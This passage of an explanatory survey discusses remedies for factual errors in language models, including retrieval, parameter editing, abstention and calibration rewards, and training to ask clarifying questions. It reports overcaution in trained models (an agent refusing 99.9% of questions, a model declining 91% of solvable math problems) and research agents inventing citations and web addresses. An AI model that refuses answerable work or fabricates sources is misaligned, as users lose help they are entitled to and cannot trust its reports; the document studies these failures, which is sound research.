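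A single left–right score can also hide biases on individual issues. According to *Political Ideology Shifts*, a test called IssueBench, which uses realistic requests for writing help, found persistent biases that varied by issue. A model that leaned left on one issue and right on another could have a neutral average score while giving one-sided help on both.

### Whether these are failures of knowledge

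The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classifies ambiguous and controversial questions as knowledge that nobody has. But in its discussion of uncertainty, it separates uncertainty caused by gaps in a model's knowledge from uncertainty caused by the input, and gives prompts with several valid answers as an example of the second kind. A tester can tell the two kinds apart by clarifying the question. If a model names three different actresses in ten answers to "Who played Annie?" but always names the right one once the tester adds the year, it already had the knowledge.

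The results from Dutta and colleagues suggest that both problems are common. Most of the AmbigQA conversations went wrong because the model made a wrong assumption about what the user meant. But even after the models had identified the intended reading, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 63%. The remaining errors are mostly failures to store or recall a fact. Phi-4, a much smaller Microsoft model, got only 34% right.

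A model can accept a false premise whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. If a model answers correctly that leopards have no wings, but still compares their flying speed with that of birds when a question assumes they can fly, it has failed to use a fact it has stored. If a user asks about the terms of an obscure treaty that never existed, the model may have stored nothing that contradicts the premise.

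A model needs information about which questions nobody can answer, and that information can go out of date. For example, it may describe a problem as unsolved when someone has solved it since the model's training data ended.

A model may give a one-sided answer to a disputed question because it lacks the opposing arguments or because it has them stored and leaves them out. A simple check is to ask it for the best case against its own answer. If it gives the opposing arguments accurately, it had them stored and failed to represent the disagreement. If it can offer only a caricature, one-sided training text may have left a gap in its knowledge. A score for which side a model takes can't distinguish the two causes.

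## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Each remedy acts on one part of the process that produces an answer, so it may work well for one kind of failure and do nothing for another.

| Failure | Example | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | The size of a little-known painting | Look the fact up, or edit the parameters |
| It stored the fact but can't recall it | It can name Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son | Train on text that states the fact in many ways, or let the model think |
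| It guesses | It invents a birthday | Reward abstention or accurate confidence, or have the model hedge |
| The context misleads it | It accepts a user's claim that Sydney is the capital | Train it to weigh a text against what it has stored |
| The question has no single answer | "Who played Annie?" | Train it to ask which version the user means |

Calderon and colleagues argue that larger models or wider training data are needed to fix missing facts, and better post-training to fix failed recall. Looking the fact up can help in both cases, because the model can then read it in the prompt.

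### Looking the answer up

In retrieval, software turns the question into a search, fetches passages from the web or a private collection, and puts them in the prompt. Deep research agents let the model run many searches before it writes a report. Retrieval needs no retraining, and the documents can be as recent as the operator likes.

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in *HalluHard*, but about three claims in ten still failed. In one example from the benchmark, a claim about the SimpleQA set of factual questions cited the right paper but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A model can make this kind of mistake if it has read only an abstract, fills a gap with what such papers usually contain, or mixes up two passages in its prompt.

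Even when a search finds the right documents, models make some errors in reading them. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) gave models the right Wikipedia documents along with each question. Llama 3.1 8B, without post-training, answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter assistant version answered 91% correctly.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations that 14 models produced when they researched 130 questions on the web. For each cited claim, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The cited pages supported between 39% of claims for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models were not always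 better, since GPT-5.4 scored 48% and the older GPT-5.2 scored 59%.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that a model confuses facts more easily when it has more source passages to combine. Part of the fall may come from their method, which treats a link at the end of a passage in the model's answer as the citation for every uncited sentence before it. If more searching leads models to write longer passages, the method will check more sentences against pages that were never meant to support them.

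Agents can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented addresses in 10.7% of citations from two deep research agents, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search. The 10.7% mostly reflects one agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, so long research does not have to produce more false ones.

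### Editing a fact in the parameters

An edit request names a subject, a relation, the old answer and the new one, for example (Prince, sibling, old name → new name). In outline, the method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris has three steps:

1. Run the model on text containing the subject's name, and record the vector *k* that activates the chosen feed-forward layer at the last token of the name.
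2. Search for an output vector *v* that makes the rest of the model produce the new answer.
3. Change the layer's parameters so that *k* now produces *v*, while its outputs for other inputs change as little as possible.

Editing one fact in a model takes far less computation than retraining it, but other facts depend on the one that changed. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of adding a new sibling for Prince. The model should then include the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do, and name the new sibling when asked for the siblings of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

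*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 edits to well-known subjects. The table pairs its results with the Prince examples.

| Type of question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (another name for him) | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Profession of Prince's sibling | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
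| Prince's mother (should not change) | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The zeros may have the same cause as other failures on questions that need two facts, because the model may identify the founder as Prince only after the edited layer has run.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), edited models gave the new answer for about 63% of the related facts that should have changed, on average across typical editing methods, but lost the right answer for about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), editing can also damage seemingly unrelated facts whose vectors are similar to the edited fact's, much like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

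Editing is therefore a poor way to keep a model up to date. Someone also has to know in advance which fact is wrong, and once they do, they can put a document with the correction in the prompt without disturbing anything else.

### Training for recall

Models answer questions about a fact more reliably when they have learned it in several wordings, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with invented biographies. Lin and colleagues extended this idea to real documents with a method called Active Reading. A model first proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline, writing and answering quiz questions, or linking a new fact to one learned earlier. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the resulting text becomes training data.

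They compared this with simpler methods on two sets of questions, using Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. One set had 3,449 obscure questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia, and the other had questions about companies' financial filings. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. For the financial set, it counts only questions that mainly ask for a piece of information from a filing.

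| Training on the source documents | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original text, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did almost as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the documents. On the full set of financial questions, many of which require reasoning, the trained model scored only 27%, compared with 44% for the untrained model with the documents. Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because a document can be reworded in a limited number of ways, while Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words.

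The experiment doesn't separate failures of recall from failures of storage. Lin and colleagues assume that mainstream models have seen these Wikipedia articles several times in pretraining, so Llama may have stored some of the answers without being able to recall them. But a model of this size has probably failed to store many others. The results give only the share of right answers, so they don't show whether the model abstains or guesses on the remaining third.

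The method requires 4 billion words to cover about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, or more than half a million words per article. Adding 16 times as many other articles to the training set sharply lowered the score on the original questions. A much higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text reversed the drop, and Lin and colleagues then generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. This approach may be worthwhile for a company with a fixed set of manuals, but retrieval is cheaper for facts that change every week. Thinking can also help a model recall facts it has already stored, without any new training.

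### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers teaches a model to guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a reward with three values instead:

r = +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

The model writes a group of responses to each training question. The algorithm then compares each response with the others by calculating its advantage:

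Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. We can calculate the advantages for groups of four responses in which one response is "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward that Wei and colleagues use for comparison, an abstention receives −1, the same as a wrong answer.

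| The other three responses | Advantage of "I don't know", two-valued reward | Advantage of "I don't know", three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |

With three reward values, training favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and discourages it when the reverse is true. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a right answer penalises abstention, but the middle row shows an exception. Nobody has to label in advance which facts the model knows, because its own responses show this during training.

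Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's results with retrieved documents in the prompt. Almost all the remaining responses are abstentions.

| | CRAG, right | CRAG, wrong | Other three sets, right | Other three sets, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 34.0% | 57.6% |
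| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 40.3% | 18.6% |

The model also abstained on the new question sets, but there it lost more right answers for each false one it avoided. Compared with training on the two-valued reward, it lost about one right answer for every five false ones avoided on CRAG, and one for every three or four on the new sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, right answers fell from 26% to 15%.

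It also carried over to school mathematics without making the model give up on problems it could solve. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A simpler method did much worse. It samples 256 answers to each training question and fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions where all 256 are wrong. The resulting model declined 91% of the mathematics problems and solved only 2%.

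It is difficult to control precisely how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the abstention reward in TruthRL from −1 to 0. The models answered nearly every question at −1 and far fewer at −0.9, but raising the reward further made little difference. In principle, a reward of −0.9 should make a model abstain only when its best answer has less than a 5% chance of being right.

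Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the sudden change. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the advantage of abstaining is +1.73 whether it earns −0.9 or 0, because the division cancels out how much more abstaining earns than a wrong answer. A similar effect may explain why, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. In contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

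*TIAR* (2026) describes a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that lets the user choose a risk level *t* between 0 and 1 and sets the reward for abstaining to 2*t* − 1. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering earns more than abstaining only when *p* is above *t*. This resembles an open rubric, except that the rule is also part of the training.

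### Refusing or hedging

A model that is unsure can also give its best answer and say how unsure it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues for this because abstaining discards too many right answers. The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75% of questions correctly, with confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers about as well as real models' scores do (an AUROC of 0.71). To reduce errors from 25% to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, at the top of the range they found in published studies, it still had to discard about 28%.

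For 100 questions, the first case works out roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the confidence threshold | 36 | 2 |
| Answers below it | 39 | 23 |

If a model refuses to give doubtful answers, the user gets only the top row, whereas a model that hedges gives both rows and marks the second as doubtful. About 63% of the doubtful answers are right, so "probably" would be a fair description of them as a group.

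Hedging helps only if it matches the model's actual uncertainty. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to everything, users can't tell which answers are more doubtful. Yona and colleagues ask for "faithful uncertainty", where a model expresses doubt when it would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They consider this easier to achieve than perfect abstention, because the wording has to match the model's own uncertainty, not the facts. This doesn't catch every error, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten can faithfully express confidence in it.

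Yona and colleagues also define a hallucination as a confident error, so a hedged falsehood no longer counts as one. The user still receives the same number of false answers, and a program that copies only the answer into a table loses the warning. A hedged guess is more useful than a refusal for a quiz question, but a drug dose that is right 63% of the time is dangerous, so the model should refuse or look it up. Yona and colleagues point out that the same uncertainty estimate could also determine when a model searches, since current search agents often look up things they could answer without searching.

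Developers can train a model to state its confidence as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

r = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. Stating the true probability *p* always earns the most, and the average reward is then *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

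They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. It answered 62.1% correctly, about the same as a model trained with an ordinary reward (63.0%), but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary reward. The improvement only partly carried over, so the model's stated percentages can't be taken literally on questions unlike those in training.

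Hedging is also hard to teach from fixed examples, because an example may teach the model to express doubt about a fact it has since learned. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of responding to its own uncertainty.

### Resisting false text without ignoring corrections

The easiest defence against false passages is to tell the model to distrust them. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) tells the model to answer from memory first, then read the passage, and assume the passage is wrong if the two disagree. A model that follows this rule loses the main benefit of retrieval, because it ignores documents such as a hospital's new guideline when its own knowledge is out of date.

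Warning a model about bad evidence may not stop it from following that evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave altered medical evidence to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, another model first flagged evidence that was implausible or dangerous. In a second, the model's own answer from memory appeared beside the evidence. Both methods made the models slightly more uncertain and more likely to note the problem as they reasoned, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. The paper concludes that the solution probably lies in training.

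*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* trains models to resist false claims and accept true ones. This is better than training for resistance alone, which would also reward a model for rejecting valid corrections. However, the method deals with persuasion in conversation, so its results may not apply to false documents found by search.

Passages can also contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured evidence that came earlier in the prompt. They propose adjusting the model's internal vectors while it runs, so that it takes more of the evidence into account. In the 2023 tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 favoured the later passage, so the direction of the bias seems to vary. An operator can check for this bias by reversing the order of the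 passages to see whether the answer changes.

### Learning when to ask

Training a model to imitate conversations that contain clarifying questions may not teach it to ask them. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), models had to get missing details from a user before writing a text. Fine-tuning on example conversations lowered Qwen 2.5's score from 0.50 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's to 0.65.

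A reward for asking clarifying questions has to cover both when to ask and what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for each question according to how much useful information it brings, and adds a bonus for asking when the user's request is ambiguous. The model asked useful questions but too few of them when trained without the bonus, and asked more often but less usefully when trained with only the bonus. The combined method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and a simulated user who always answers helpfully. The paper tests it only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

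Training can also make a model stop asking clarifying questions too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which object a speaker meant. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. The opposite error is also common. When told to ask for clarification, GPT-5.4 began asking for details the user had already given. An extra question is a small burden when a wrong assumption would waste an hour's work, but it is annoying when nearly everyone means the same thing by a request.

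### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Missing, new and unrecalled facts | Misread sources, false documents | Search time and a longer prompt |
| Editing | One known error | Most facts reached through another fact | Damage to related facts |
| Varied study text | Missing or unrecalled facts in a chosen collection | Later changes, guessing | Very large amounts of generated text |
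| Abstention rewards | Many guesses | Confident errors, the missing facts themselves | Right answers withheld |
| Hedging | False confidence | The false answers, now marked as doubtful | The user has to check more answers |
| Training against false text | Unjustified changes of answer | Conflicts where neither source is clearly better | Valid corrections rejected, if training is one-sided |
| Clarifying questions | Wrong assumptions about what the user means | Missing facts, disputes about values | An extra turn, sometimes a pointless one |

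Wei and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of retrieval and abstention rewards, because they tested both with the same model and questions. These are Llama's results on CRAG:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention rewards only | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Both | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

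Retrieval alone gave the model more right answers but hardly reduced the false ones, because the model also abstained less. Abstention rewards alone removed most of the false answers and about one right answer in 30, but left 45% of the questions unanswered. With both, the model gave the most right answers and fewer than half as many false ones as with retrieval alone. Retrieval alone reduced false answers more for Qwen, from 48% to 38%. A stronger model that reads documents more accurately might gain more from retrieval and so need to abstain less.
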